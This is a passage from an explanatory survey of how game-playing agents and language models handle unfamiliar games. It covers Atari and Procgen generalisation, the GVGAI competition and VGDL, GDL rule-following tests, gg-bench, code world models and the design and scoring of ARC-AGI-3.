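Some of these modes are harder than the original, which could explain part of the drop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. In its version of Freeway, the cars stand still, and in its version of Pong, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. In normal Pong, the opponent follows the ball up and down, and earlier research had found that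 trained agents used the opponent's position to work out where the ball was.

Every kind of agent tested scored significantly lower overall on the changed games. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels had the smallest drop, 20%. One pixel-based agent, IMPALA, still averaged above the human level despite its drop. The researchers also had 128 people practise one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both the original and a changed version. The participants maintained their scores on many of the variations. This comparison supports the conclusion that the agents had relied on shortcuts, though people also bring a lifetime of experience with objects and movement to the task.

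Agents may specialise so narrowly because an Atari game shows them almost the same situations again and again. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates new levels, so that researchers can train agents on some levels and test them on others. In almost all the games, agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones, and in some cases they needed 10,000 training levels before the gap closed. When Cobbe and colleagues imitated Atari by always presenting the levels in the same order, agents in most games became competent at the first several levels. Tests with the levels in random order showed that these agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general.

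Better training methods have helped, but unevenly. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that its method scored 18.5 on the test levels of the Procgen game BigFish, compared with 3.7 for a standard method. On Ninja, another Procgen game, the scores were 6.8 and 5.9. The test levels also came from the same games the agents trained on, so they were less novel than a new game would be.

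### VGDL and the secret games

Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016), in *General Video Game AI*, shared Pell's objection to contests in a single game. Their GVGAI competition therefore ran every entry on games that the entrants had never seen, not just on new levels of familiar games.

This required a steady supply of new games, which the organisers wrote in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL file lists the kinds of object in a game, what happens when two of them collide, and how the game ends. In the following small example, the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door.

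```
BasicGame
    SpriteSet
        door   > Immovable
        key    > Immovable
        avatar > MovingAvatar
            nokey   >
            withkey >
    LevelMapping
        D > door
        K > key
        A > nokey
    InteractionSet
        avatar wall  > stepBack
        nokey door   > stepBack
        nokey key    > transformTo stype=withkey killSecond=True
        door withkey > killSprite scoreChange=1
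    TerminationSet
        SpriteCounter stype=door limit=0 win=True
        Timeout limit=500 win=False
```

A separate text file draws the level, with *w* for a wall:

```
wwwwwww
wA..K.w
w....Dw
wwwwwww
```

The player moves three steps right and reaches the key. The third line of the *InteractionSet* then removes the key and changes the player's object from *nokey* to *withkey*. The player moves one step right and one step down to the door, which disappears and gives one point. The player wins because no doors remain. Without the key, the player would have bounced off the door.

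A description of such a game is much shorter in VGDL than it would be in the Stanford competition's GDL, because the software already defines words like *MovingAvatar* and *stepBack*. But a designer who wants a new kind of behaviour has to add it to the software first, which GDL doesn't require.

The contest's players were not given the VGDL file. They received each object's position, a number for its type and a broad category such as "resource" or "portal", as well as the score, the available actions and a history of collisions. They therefore did not have to interpret pixels, which is a large part of the Atari task. The categories also provided hints, since a resource is something the player can collect.

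Each contest had a public set of ten games for practice, a private set for preliminary rankings and another private set for the final. Every game had five levels. In each game of the final, entries were ranked by their share of wins, with ties broken by score and then by speed, and the top ten received from 25 points down to 1. This scoring favoured breadth, since an entry that came third in all ten games got 150 points, while one that came first in five and outside the top ten in the others got 125.

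### Playing with and without a simulator

In the planning track, which attracted most of the entrants, each program had a simulator of the game but was not given the rules. It could copy the current situation, try an action and see one possible result without making a real move. It had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move, and it was disqualified if a move took more than 50 milliseconds.

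Even with a simulator, the competition winners won only about half of their games. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in a later survey, also called *General Video Game AI*, that common search methods struggled to win more than a quarter of the time across the full set of at least 100 single-player games. Most attempted improvements helped in some games but made no difference or did harm in others.

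The best method depended heavily on the game. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives win rates for several of the contest's programs in six games. OLETS, the tree-search program that won in 2014, won 68% of its attempts at Escape, while the sample program for Monte Carlo tree search won none. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the sample program won 40% of its attempts and OLETS won 24%. Both won every attempt at Aliens.

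YOLOBOT, which won four of the single-player planning contests between 2015 and 2018, chose its search method to suit each game. It first checked whether the same action always had the same result. If so, it searched systematically for a winning sequence, and if chance played a part, it switched to Monte Carlo tree search. This let it win a wider range of games, but its developers had supplied both methods and the rule for choosing between them.

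The rankings also depended on conditions that the contest kept fixed. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe a study in which researchers made the simulator inaccurate or sometimes replaced a program's chosen move with a different one. The previously strong programs did worse, and the simple sample programs rose to the top.

The learning track took the simulator away, so programs had to learn by playing. In 2017 they had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game before a test on two others. A basic version of Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, won. The 2018 contest allowed unlimited training on two levels of each of three known games and tested the programs on three secret levels. These were the scores in one of the games:

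| Player | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritized Dueling DQN | 36.8 | −1 | −2 |
| A2C | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| Winning entry | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random play | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS (with simulator) | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

DQN, Prioritized Dueling DQN and A2C were the organisers' own examples and did not compete. DQN beat even OLETS on level 3, which closely resembled one of the training levels, but did about as badly as random play on the other two levels. No learning program scored anything in the second game, and in the third the winning entry was roughly level with random play. Only one group entered the 2018 track, with two programs, so these results are weak evidence of how well learning methods could have done. However, they agree with the much larger Procgen experiments.

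### Language models on the same games

GVGAI-LLM tests language models on 118 of these games but gives the models the rules. Software translates each game's VGDL file into sentences stating, for example, that a key disappears when the player touches it. At every step the model receives these rules, a map of the level made of text characters, its own position and the list of actions, and replies with one action. In the standard setup it gets no record of earlier steps. It also has no simulator, so it must work out the effect of a move from the rules.

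Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 540 levels of the 118 games. It won 10% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the levels. Only about half of its steps had any effect on the game. They then gave nine models 25 attempts at each of six games of varying difficulty. The table shows the percentage of wins for four of the models and for OLETS. The human-designed Sokoban levels need longer plans than the generated ones.

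| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban | Sokoban (human-designed) | Zelda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 52 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 56 | 24 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 68 | 4 | 76 |
| OLETS | 100 | 56 | 68 | 24 | 0 | 76 |

The models that reason at length before answering did far better than most of the others. Gemini 3 Flash beat OLETS in Escape and on the generated Sokoban levels and tied with it in Zelda. DeepSeek-R3.2 won about a quarter of its attempts at the human-designed Sokoban levels, while the search programs won none of theirs. But no language model won any attempt at Boulderdash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap a careless player.

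These results are not directly comparable because OLETS had a simulator but not the rules, while the language models were given the rules without a simulator. The games are also public now, and many are based on well-known arcade titles, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of games such as Sokoban. The original contest prevented this by keeping its games secret.

Many failures came from misreading the map. Models confused rows with columns, or treated two distant objects as adjacent. In lost games they walked into walls for an average of 137 consecutive steps, compared with 14 in games they won. When the player picks up a key, its symbol changes from *nokey* to *withkey*. Some models then acted as if the player had vanished, although the rules they were given described the change. Others stood still when they needed to walk to a key or a switch.

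To test whether a lack of memory explained the repeated collisions, Li and colleagues also gave six of the models a history of recent states and actions. The results were mixed. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 0% to 52% in Aliens, where it helps to know how the enemies have been moving, but o3-mini's fell from 52% to 16% in Sokoban and from 72% to 40% in Zelda. None of the differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

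The newer models' scores come from a 2026 revision of the paper and show how quickly such results go out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash won 12% of its attempts at Escape and none at Sokoban, while Gemini 3 Flash won 96% at Escape and 68% at Sokoban. The zeros in Boulderdash come from nine models tested in one harness, and newer models may do better.

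## Language models that are given the rules of an unfamiliar game

A language model that has read the rules of a game can still lose because it misapplies a rule and so misjudges what a move does, or because it understands every move but chooses badly. Win rates such as the zeros in Boulderdash don't distinguish between these causes, so researchers have also tested for each separately. Other researchers, instead of asking the model for moves, have it write the rules as a program, which a search method like those of the Stanford contest then uses to play.

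### Applying the rules

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the job that the game manager did in the Stanford contest. They took 35 games written in GDL and checked every answer against an ordinary GDL interpreter, so the scores don't depend on an opponent or on how well anyone plays. The models had four tasks:

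1. Given a position and the players' moves, write out the next position.
2. Given a position, list every legal move.
3. Given the moves for the first five steps of a game, write out the position they lead to.
4. Choose legal moves for five steps from the start of a game and write out the resulting position.

A position in GDL is a set of facts, so an answer can be scored in two ways. Overlap, or the Jaccard index, is the number of facts the answer shares with the correct position, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact match requires every fact to be right. Suppose a board game uses one fact for each of 64 squares and one for whose turn it is. A typical move changes two squares and the turn, so a model that just repeated the old position would share 62 facts out of 68 and get an overlap of 0.91.

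The table shows the share of exact matches, with the overlap in brackets.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 95.6% (0.995) | 83.6% (0.977) | 80.6% (0.975) | 31.3% (0.823) |
| Legal moves | 83.9% (0.963) | 69.1% (0.886) | 71.1% (0.865) | 14.1% (0.486) |
| Position after five given steps | 73.4% (0.865) | 59.1% (0.843) | 38.9% (0.688) | 13.3% (0.493) |
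| Five steps of the model's own | 65.3% (0.808) | 46.9% (0.616) | 34.7% (0.561) | 9.6% (0.175) |

Exact matches better indicate how well a model would play, because a player that carries a wrong fact forward will reason from it on every later move. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got each step right 95.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get five steps in a row right 80% of the time. Its actual five-step score was slightly lower, at 73.4%, but that task also required it to derive the starting position.

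Listing all the legal moves is harder than applying one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 85% of next positions exactly right but only 15% of the lists of legal moves. Applying a move requires following the consequences of one action, while a complete list requires trying every rule on every piece.

Some failures had little to do with reasoning. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30% of the five-step positions right, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them right. Pro's overlap was also exactly 0.30, so all its other answers scored zero. Świechowski and colleagues report that Pro recognised all the relevant facts but repeatedly misplaced brackets, and their scoring gives zero to any answer the software can't read.

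Other errors came from common sense. A GDL fact disappears unless a rule carries it over, as heap(3) did in the Nim example. In two small versions of draughts, no rule carries over the facts about the white squares, which no piece can use, but the models often kept them. The GDL file for farmers, a game about growing and buying goods, is missing two rules, apparently by mistake, so a player who acquires one kind of item loses any other kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the description contained mistakes. But when asked only to work out the next position, the models applied the missing rules without mentioning them.

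Correcting a rule that looks like a mistake is a serious fault in a test of unfamiliar games, since the rule may well be part of the game. A person helping friends with a badly written rulebook might do the same.

### The renaming test

Names like "rook" and "capture" could let a model predict the next position from what it knows about chess, without following the rules it has received. To check this, the researchers replaced every name except GDL's own keywords and left the structure of the rules unchanged. They did this in three ways, with numbered terms (term1, term2), ordinary dictionary words (chair, forest) or random strings of letters and digits. These are the shares of five-step positions that the models then got exactly right:

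| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered terms | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

All four models performed worst when the names in the rules were replaced with dictionary words. If the models ignored what names mean, "chair" would be no worse than a random string, so the meanings evidently interfere. Numbered terms have no misleading meaning, but they look alike, which may make them harder to tell apart.

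Świechowski and colleagues call the loss mild and conclude that the models can reason over several steps without familiar words. That fits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept most of its ability, but not GPT-OSS, which lost four fifths of its exact matches even with random strings. The names also mattered more over longer sequences. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's disadvantage grew from 9 percentage points after one step to 18 after ten.

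The test cannot rule out memory altogether. Chess with scrambled names still has an eight-by-eight board and six kinds of piece, and a model might recognise it from that.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) provides some evidence about newer models, but from a familiar game, Chinese chess. It tests agents, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, that can try out a line of moves before they play. Of the one-move lines, 96.3% were legal, compared with 47.6% of lines of three or four moves and 37.4% of lines of five to eight. Independent errors at the one-move rate would leave about 74% of eight-move lines legal, so they don't explain the whole drop. Part of the drop may be because different models submitted lines of different lengths. GPT-5.5, for instance, mostly tried single moves.

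### Playing games that a model invented

Most tests of move choice give the model a list of legal moves, which removes much of the difficulty described above. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such test, gg-bench. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then the code for each game. Software discarded games that crashed, never seemed to end or had too many possible moves.

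To create an opponent for each game, the researchers had a neural network play a million steps against earlier versions of itself and saved four versions along the way. They matched these versions against one another and kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, which left 126 games. The losing version became the language models' opponent, which guaranteed that some player could beat it. During matches, this opponent simulated 100 continuations before each move.

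Each language model played every game 30 times. On each turn it received the rules, the current position and the valid moves with an explanation of each.

| Model | Wins |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three models, which reason at length before they answer, won more than three times as often as the others but still lost most of their games. In Cross Over, where each side moves pieces along a track to invade the other's territory, o1 gave up a piece, won one back, left its own end undefended and kept one piece in its starting position throughout.

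These percentages are hard to interpret. The opponent's strength varies from game to game because it depends on how much the network had learned when the researchers saved that version. In a very small game it might play almost perfectly. The researchers played ten of the games to check the code, but they did not measure how often people win, so there is no human baseline for judging whether 36% is poor.

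### Whether such games are new to models

Verma and colleagues wanted games that a model could not have memorised. They measured the variety of the collection with software for detecting plagiarised code, which scores similarity from 0 to 1. A typical game's closest match in the collection scored 0.41, compared with 0.72 for a set of known plagiarised programs. This shows that the games differ from one another, but not how much they differ from games that already existed, a question Verma and colleagues left to future work.

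Some of the games are certainly not new. In Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, no claimed square may touch another, and a player who can't move loses. Mathematicians call this game Node Kayles on a path, and close relatives of it have been in the literature since the 1930s. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves in the other half of the line, so a model that knows this trick from other games needs no new insight.

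The model that writes the games seems to tend towards familiar ones. When Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o write them, only 10 of 1,000 passed the filters, and 8 of those were nearly identical versions of noughts and crosses. The games by o1 were much more varied, but filtering raised the share of games about choosing and manipulating numbers from 20% to 37%. It also cut the share of combat games from 31% to 9%, probably because the winning conditions of combat games are harder to describe and program. The remaining games are closer to what a model can easily write than to the full range of games people play.

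The model o1 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the games. It had the highest win rate, but its lead over the other reasoning models is within the margin of error, so the results neither confirm nor rule out such an advantage.

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. A novel game must have new underlying structure that the player has to discover, and unseen variations on a familiar structure don't count. No game with given rules could fully meet this standard. Still, the distinction between new rules and new structure applies to gg-bench, because a rulebook that no model has seen before can easily describe a game whose strategy is common knowledge.

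New games can also come from a generator with adjustable settings, as in Pell's Metagame. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for two-player card games with betting. In one of its games, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck. The players bet, may pay to look at an opponent's card, bet again and sometimes swap cards. The player with the highest total wins, with three points added for a pair of jacks and three subtracted for each king. Probably nobody has played this game before, but poker players will find much of it familiar. The researchers accept this because they want to rule out memorised solutions while still measuring the transfer of general strategic knowledge.

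In their tournament, twelve models, some of them from September 2026, played 50 games. The best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.72 chips per game above the field, though several others were too close to it to separate. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.56 below the field. For 27 of the games, the researchers could calculate equilibrium play, which no opponent can exploit. Five leading models broke even against it, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra lost nothing on 99.1% of its decisions.

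This is far better than any 2025 result from gg-bench, but it has limits. The hardest games were too large to solve, and an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit an opponent's habits. The models were weaker at reading opponents. In five games, they faced programs with a fixed strategy. GPT-5.4 did about as well as possible when the researchers disclosed the strategy, and got 81% of the way from the worst possible response to the best when they hid it.

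To test other kinds of game, the researchers used the same software to build three more card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The ranking of ten models on these six games had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the original 50. This is some evidence of breadth within two-player games with given rules.

### Judging a game before playing it

A player who has just read the rules of a game needs some idea of what kind of game it is, for example whether moving first is an advantage. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's judgements at this point. It used 121 games related to noughts and crosses, most of them new, with changes such as a larger board or a rule that only diagonals count. More than 450 people estimated the games' likely results and how much fun they would be, without playing them.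 About 20 people answered each question about each game.

For 78 of the games, the researchers could work out the result of perfect play. They measured how closely each set of estimates followed it using R², the share of the variation between games that the estimates account for. R² was 0.62 for people, 0.31 for GPT-4 when it answered at once and 0.38 when it wrote out its reasoning. Among the reasoning models, it was 0.50 for o1, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. A program that simulated the games with Monte Carlo tree search reached 0.89.

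By this measure, the estimates o3 and GPT-5 gave for unfamiliar games were better than the average of the human estimates. Agreement with the human estimates rose from GPT-4 to o3 and then fell with GPT-5, so a test that rewards resemblance to people would have ranked GPT-5 below o3. Agreement fell because people who are new to a game make systematic mistakes and GPT-5 made fewer of them.

How the models reach their estimates is less clear. In its written reasoning, which is open to inspection, DeepSeek-R1 simulated play relatively rarely and more often compared the game with one it knew or tried to calculate the answer. Comparison works well when every game resembles noughts and crosses, but the study gives little indication of how the models would judge a game unlike any they know. The models also did not spend noticeably more reasoning on the games that differed most from the original.

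Estimates of fun were more erratic, and those from newer models were not consistently closer to people's. There is no correct answer for how fun a game is, so this part of the study measures agreement with human taste more than skill at games.

### Writing the rules as a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, took the choice of moves away from the language model. Their system, from Google DeepMind, uses the model to produce a code world model, which is a Python program that behaves like the game. It works in five steps:

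1. The system plays five games with random moves and records every position, the legal moves and the payoffs.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules in English together with these records and writes the program. One function lists the legal moves, another returns the position after a move, and others give the payoffs and what each player can see.
3. The system turns the records into tests. If one of them were a game of Nim in which white takes one stone from a heap of three, a test would check that the program returns a heap of two with black to move.
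4. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program. The system keeps several versions and mostly picks the more promising ones for revision. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 requests to the model.
5. During play, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations in the finished program before each move.

The system can also prompt Gemini for an evaluation function. There are no records of positions' true values, so the system runs a tournament between several candidate functions inside the program and keeps the best one.

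Lehrach and colleagues tried this on ten games. They had invented four of them, so no code for those four existed online. In the five games without hidden information, every program passed its tests. Noughts and crosses took two requests to Gemini, and backgammon took about 17. On new sample games, the programs predicted every step correctly except in backgammon, where they got 99.9% right.

The opponent was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison is between two uses of one model. As the opponent, it read the same rules and sample games and chose its own moves. The table gives the system's wins in 100 games as first player and 100 as second. A player forfeits if it fails to make a legal move.

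| Game | Invented for the study | Wins (first / second) | Of these, by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | no | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Connect Four | no | 100 / 100 | 2 / 1 |
| Backgammon | no | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | yes | 89 / 93 | 0 / 0 |
| Generalised chess | yes | 100 / 100 | 92 / 97 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | yes | 91 / 75 | 16 / 0 |
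| Hand of War (hidden information) | yes | 35 / 33 | 16 / 0 |

The remaining games of noughts and crosses were draws. Connect Four and the generalised noughts and crosses are the clearest successes, because Gemini made legal moves in them and still lost. In backgammon and generalised chess, almost all the wins were by forfeit. Unlike gg-bench, the software did not tell players which moves were legal, so these results mostly reflect the weakness at identifying legal chess moves that the GDL study found. They don't show that Gemini would have lost as heavily if it had been given a list of legal moves.

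### Hidden information

In a card game, the search also needs guesses about what the player can't see. Gemini therefore writes another function that takes everything the player has observed and generates a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, that would explain those observations. A test replays this history in the program and checks that the player would have seen the same things. The search then uses many such guesses.

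Hand of War is the only one of the ten games that the paper reports as a defeat for the system. The system lost 56 games to Gemini as first player and 62 as second. It forfeited 39 of those 62 by making an illegal move or crashing. It also lost by similar margins to an opponent that played at random.

Gin rummy has an intricate scoring procedure, and after 500 requests the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of its test predictions wrong. The paper counts gin rummy as a win over Gemini, but Gemini forfeited 99% of its games as one player and all of them as the other. The system itself forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules.

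The five sample games in these trials revealed the hidden cards afterwards, which someone learning a real card game could not count on. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a version in which the cards stayed hidden throughout, so the tests could check only whether a proposed history matched what the player had seen. The accuracy of the programs' guesses fell, from 100% to 67% in a bargaining game, but the system's play suffered less than one might expect. It won 69 and 71 of its games at Quadranto, and did better than before at Hand of War.

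### Programs that pass their tests and still lose

The sample games came from random players, who rarely reach the positions that decide a game between good players. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied the consequences, mainly with GPT-5.4. He gave a small board game a tiebreak that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the tiebreak can pass every test and be right about more than 98% of the positions the search examines. But a search using such a program scored 40.4% against one using the true rules, compared with 49.5% for an even match.

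The chance that *N* random games never show a rule that comes up with probability *r* is

(1 − r)^N

This tiebreak has an 88% chance of not appearing in five sample games and an 8% chance of not appearing in 100. The expected harm is this chance multiplied by how much the missing rule worsens play.

More examples did not fix the programs. Aguilar Martín showed the models positions in which the tiebreak had decided the game, and they still did not add it. He concludes that the models translate rules they have read but don't infer missing ones. This seems to conflict with farmers, where models supplied missing rules without being asked. The difference may be that the missing rules in farmers were ones anyone would expect, while the tiebreak was arbitrary. Agents that write code for games with hidden rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, also have to infer arbitrary rules, but they can choose which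 actions to try.

An easy remedy is to include some skilled play in the tests. In another of his games, a faulty program passed all the checks from 2,000 randomly played games and then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

The backgammon result may have a similar cause. Lehrach and colleagues write that in every game without hidden information, their system played about as well as a search that used the true rules. But in their detailed results, the system lost 92% of its backgammon games to that search as first player and 93% as second, although its program was 99.9% accurate. They do not investigate why it lost so often.

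*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) also found that passing basic checks is weak evidence that a program is correct. Of 135 programs that models wrote for nine games, 134 passed. Their agreement with reference versions over the first three moves averaged only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. The true gap could be smaller, because two correct programs may name and arrange things differently, which makes agreement hard to measure.

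### Which part deserves the credit

A code world model works much like a Stanford player, with a general search that runs on a program of the rules. In the Stanford contest, people had to write each game in GDL, but here the language model can write the program from an ordinary rulebook. The language model therefore widens the range of games the system can play. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) tries to get much smaller models to write such programs.

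Most of the playing strength comes from the search, which Lehrach and colleagues supplied. The evaluation functions that Gemini wrote improved play in only two of the ten games. The researchers also tried replacing the search with a neural network trained by playing games inside the same rules programs. In Connect Four, the network beat Gemini in 92 games as first player but only 2 as second, and it lost all 200 of its games against the search.

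Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, separated search from game knowledge more carefully. They point out that a mediocre search can look strong when it has accurate knowledge of the game. In their system, a language model repeatedly rewrites the code of a single search method used for every game. It separately writes knowledge for each game, such as which moves look promising and how good a position is. To test the search method, they gave it and 15 established methods the same knowledge, so any difference in results had to come from the search.

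The new search methods also worked on games that were not used to develop them. They ranked above a standard method of the kind AlphaZero uses in 62% of 19 such games, including Amazons and Hanabi, and in 70% of another 360 games whose written rules a model had turned into code.

The same system did badly against programs built for a single game, and strong engines beat it nearly every time. Even against engines on their easiest settings, it scored 32% to 41% in Othello, at most 10% in Go on a small board and at most 7% in chess. Li and colleagues conclude that a general search improves on the available knowledge of a game but cannot make up for missing knowledge.

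A high score is therefore due in large part to the harness, which includes the search, the tests and the loop that sends back error messages. People designed all of these with board and card games in mind. Two comparisons that Lehrach and colleagues ran help to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Playing against a search with the true rules shows how much strength is lost by using the model's translation of the rules. Playing against the same model without a search shows how much the search adds, provided both sides know which moves are legal.

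## ARC-AGI-3: how a test with hidden rules is built and scored

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out by playing what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released the set in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of static puzzles that came with a few worked examples. In the games, the player also has to decide what information to look for.

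### What the player sees and can do

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game offers a selection from five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. In ARC Prize's documentation, four of the keys loosely correspond to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and pick one up in another. The player is told which actions are available, but not what they do or where a click has an effect. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reflexes don't help.

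The public games have six to ten levels each. Players earn no points within a level, so their only feedback is completing it (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*). The official prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise contains only instructions for replying.

### The first level of ls20

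Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists what is on the opening screen of the public game ls20. A blue and orange square and a small white and grey plus sign stand on a tiled floor. Further up is a black box with a small blue shape inside. The edge of the screen shows a larger blue shape, a yellow bar and three red squares. A newcomer with four arrow keys might proceed like this:

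1. Press "up". The blue and orange square moves up one tile and the yellow bar gets shorter. The player therefore probably controls the square, and the bar probably counts the remaining moves.
2. Walk to the black box, whose only opening is five steps from the start. This does not finish the level.
3. Compare the two blue shapes. The one at the edge of the screen is the one in the box at twice the size and turned by 90 degrees, so perhaps they have to match.
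4. Step on the plus sign, which is six steps from the start. The shape at the edge of the screen changes.
5. Go back to the box once the shapes match. The level ends.

If the bar runs out first, the level starts again, and the red squares turn out to be lives.

People make many of these guesses without noticing. In *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) describes writing programs to solve two of the preview games. About 80% of the code dealt with reading the screen. Sawtell-Rickson knew at a glance that a row of dots showed how many steps were left, but had to build that knowledge into the program.

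Guesses about what each object does need testing, because they often fail in other games. Banwait wrote software that makes these guesses from the opening screen. In games not used to develop it, the software correctly identified the object the player controls in 6 of 14 cases and the move counter in 10 of 20.

Later levels build on the first. In the 2025 preview version of ls20, the second level added objects that refill the move counter, the third made colour matter as well as shape, and the last hid part of the map.

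### Design rules and random play

The foundation set up its own game studio. Its designers may rely only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic understanding that doesn't depend on schooling or culture. This covers the persistence of objects, simple geometry such as symmetry and enclosure, everyday physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The designers may not use numbers, letters, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". Each game is named with a four-character code because a descriptive name could reveal its goal.

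The game ls20 doesn't quite keep to these rules, because it uses two video game conventions: a bar that shrinks with every move and a row of lives. Many of the human testers will have encountered these before, as will any model trained on text about video games.

Every game needs several mechanics, because difficulty is supposed to come from combining them. The designers consider it a mistake to build a game that only makes one mechanic bigger. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random play sometimes completes it.

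The 2025 preview had shown that luck could go further than that. In Rudakov and colleagues' experiments, a player that chose its actions at random completed six levels of the three private preview games within 4,000 actions per game. The best language-model entry had completed five. For the full release, software therefore plays each game at random before the game can enter the set:

- A run of up to 50,000 steps looks for levels that a player can win by accident.
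- A run of up to a million steps checks that no level after the first falls to random play.
- Another million steps across all levels look for crashes, faulty frames and rare bugs.

Another program maps the states of a level as a graph and estimates the probability that random play wins, which may be at most 1 in 10,000. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives a probability of 1 in 355 for the first level of ls20, so the limit evidently does not apply to tutorial levels.

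These checks guard against blind luck but not against systematic search. Rudakov and colleagues also built a program that records every state it reaches and heads for the nearest untried action. It learns nothing about the rules, yet it completed a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels in eight-hour runs. ARC-AGI-3 counters such methods mainly through its scoring, which gives little credit for a solution that takes thousands of actions.

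### The novelty check

Every game has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To compare two of its own games, the foundation asked whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solution programs. If so, the games are probably too similar.

This test is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose the separate programs for two games have 300 lines each, or 600 in total. If 200 lines in each program do the same job, a joint program needs those 200 plus 100 for each game, or 400 in total. That is only a third shorter than the two separate programs, so the pair passes even though two thirds of each program is shared.

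Hardly any pair of games can fail this check. A program that solves both games also solves the harder one, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program for that game, which already makes up at least half of the combined length of the two separate programs. If both separate programs are as short as possible, a pair fails only if one program solves both games unchanged. Real programs contain some padding, so a few pairs of very similar games may fail too. The check can catch near-duplicates, but the variety of the set depends mainly on the designers' judgement.

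### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them. They had one attempt at each game they played, with a reminder to finish after 20 minutes and a cut-off at 30. The technical report gives 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.

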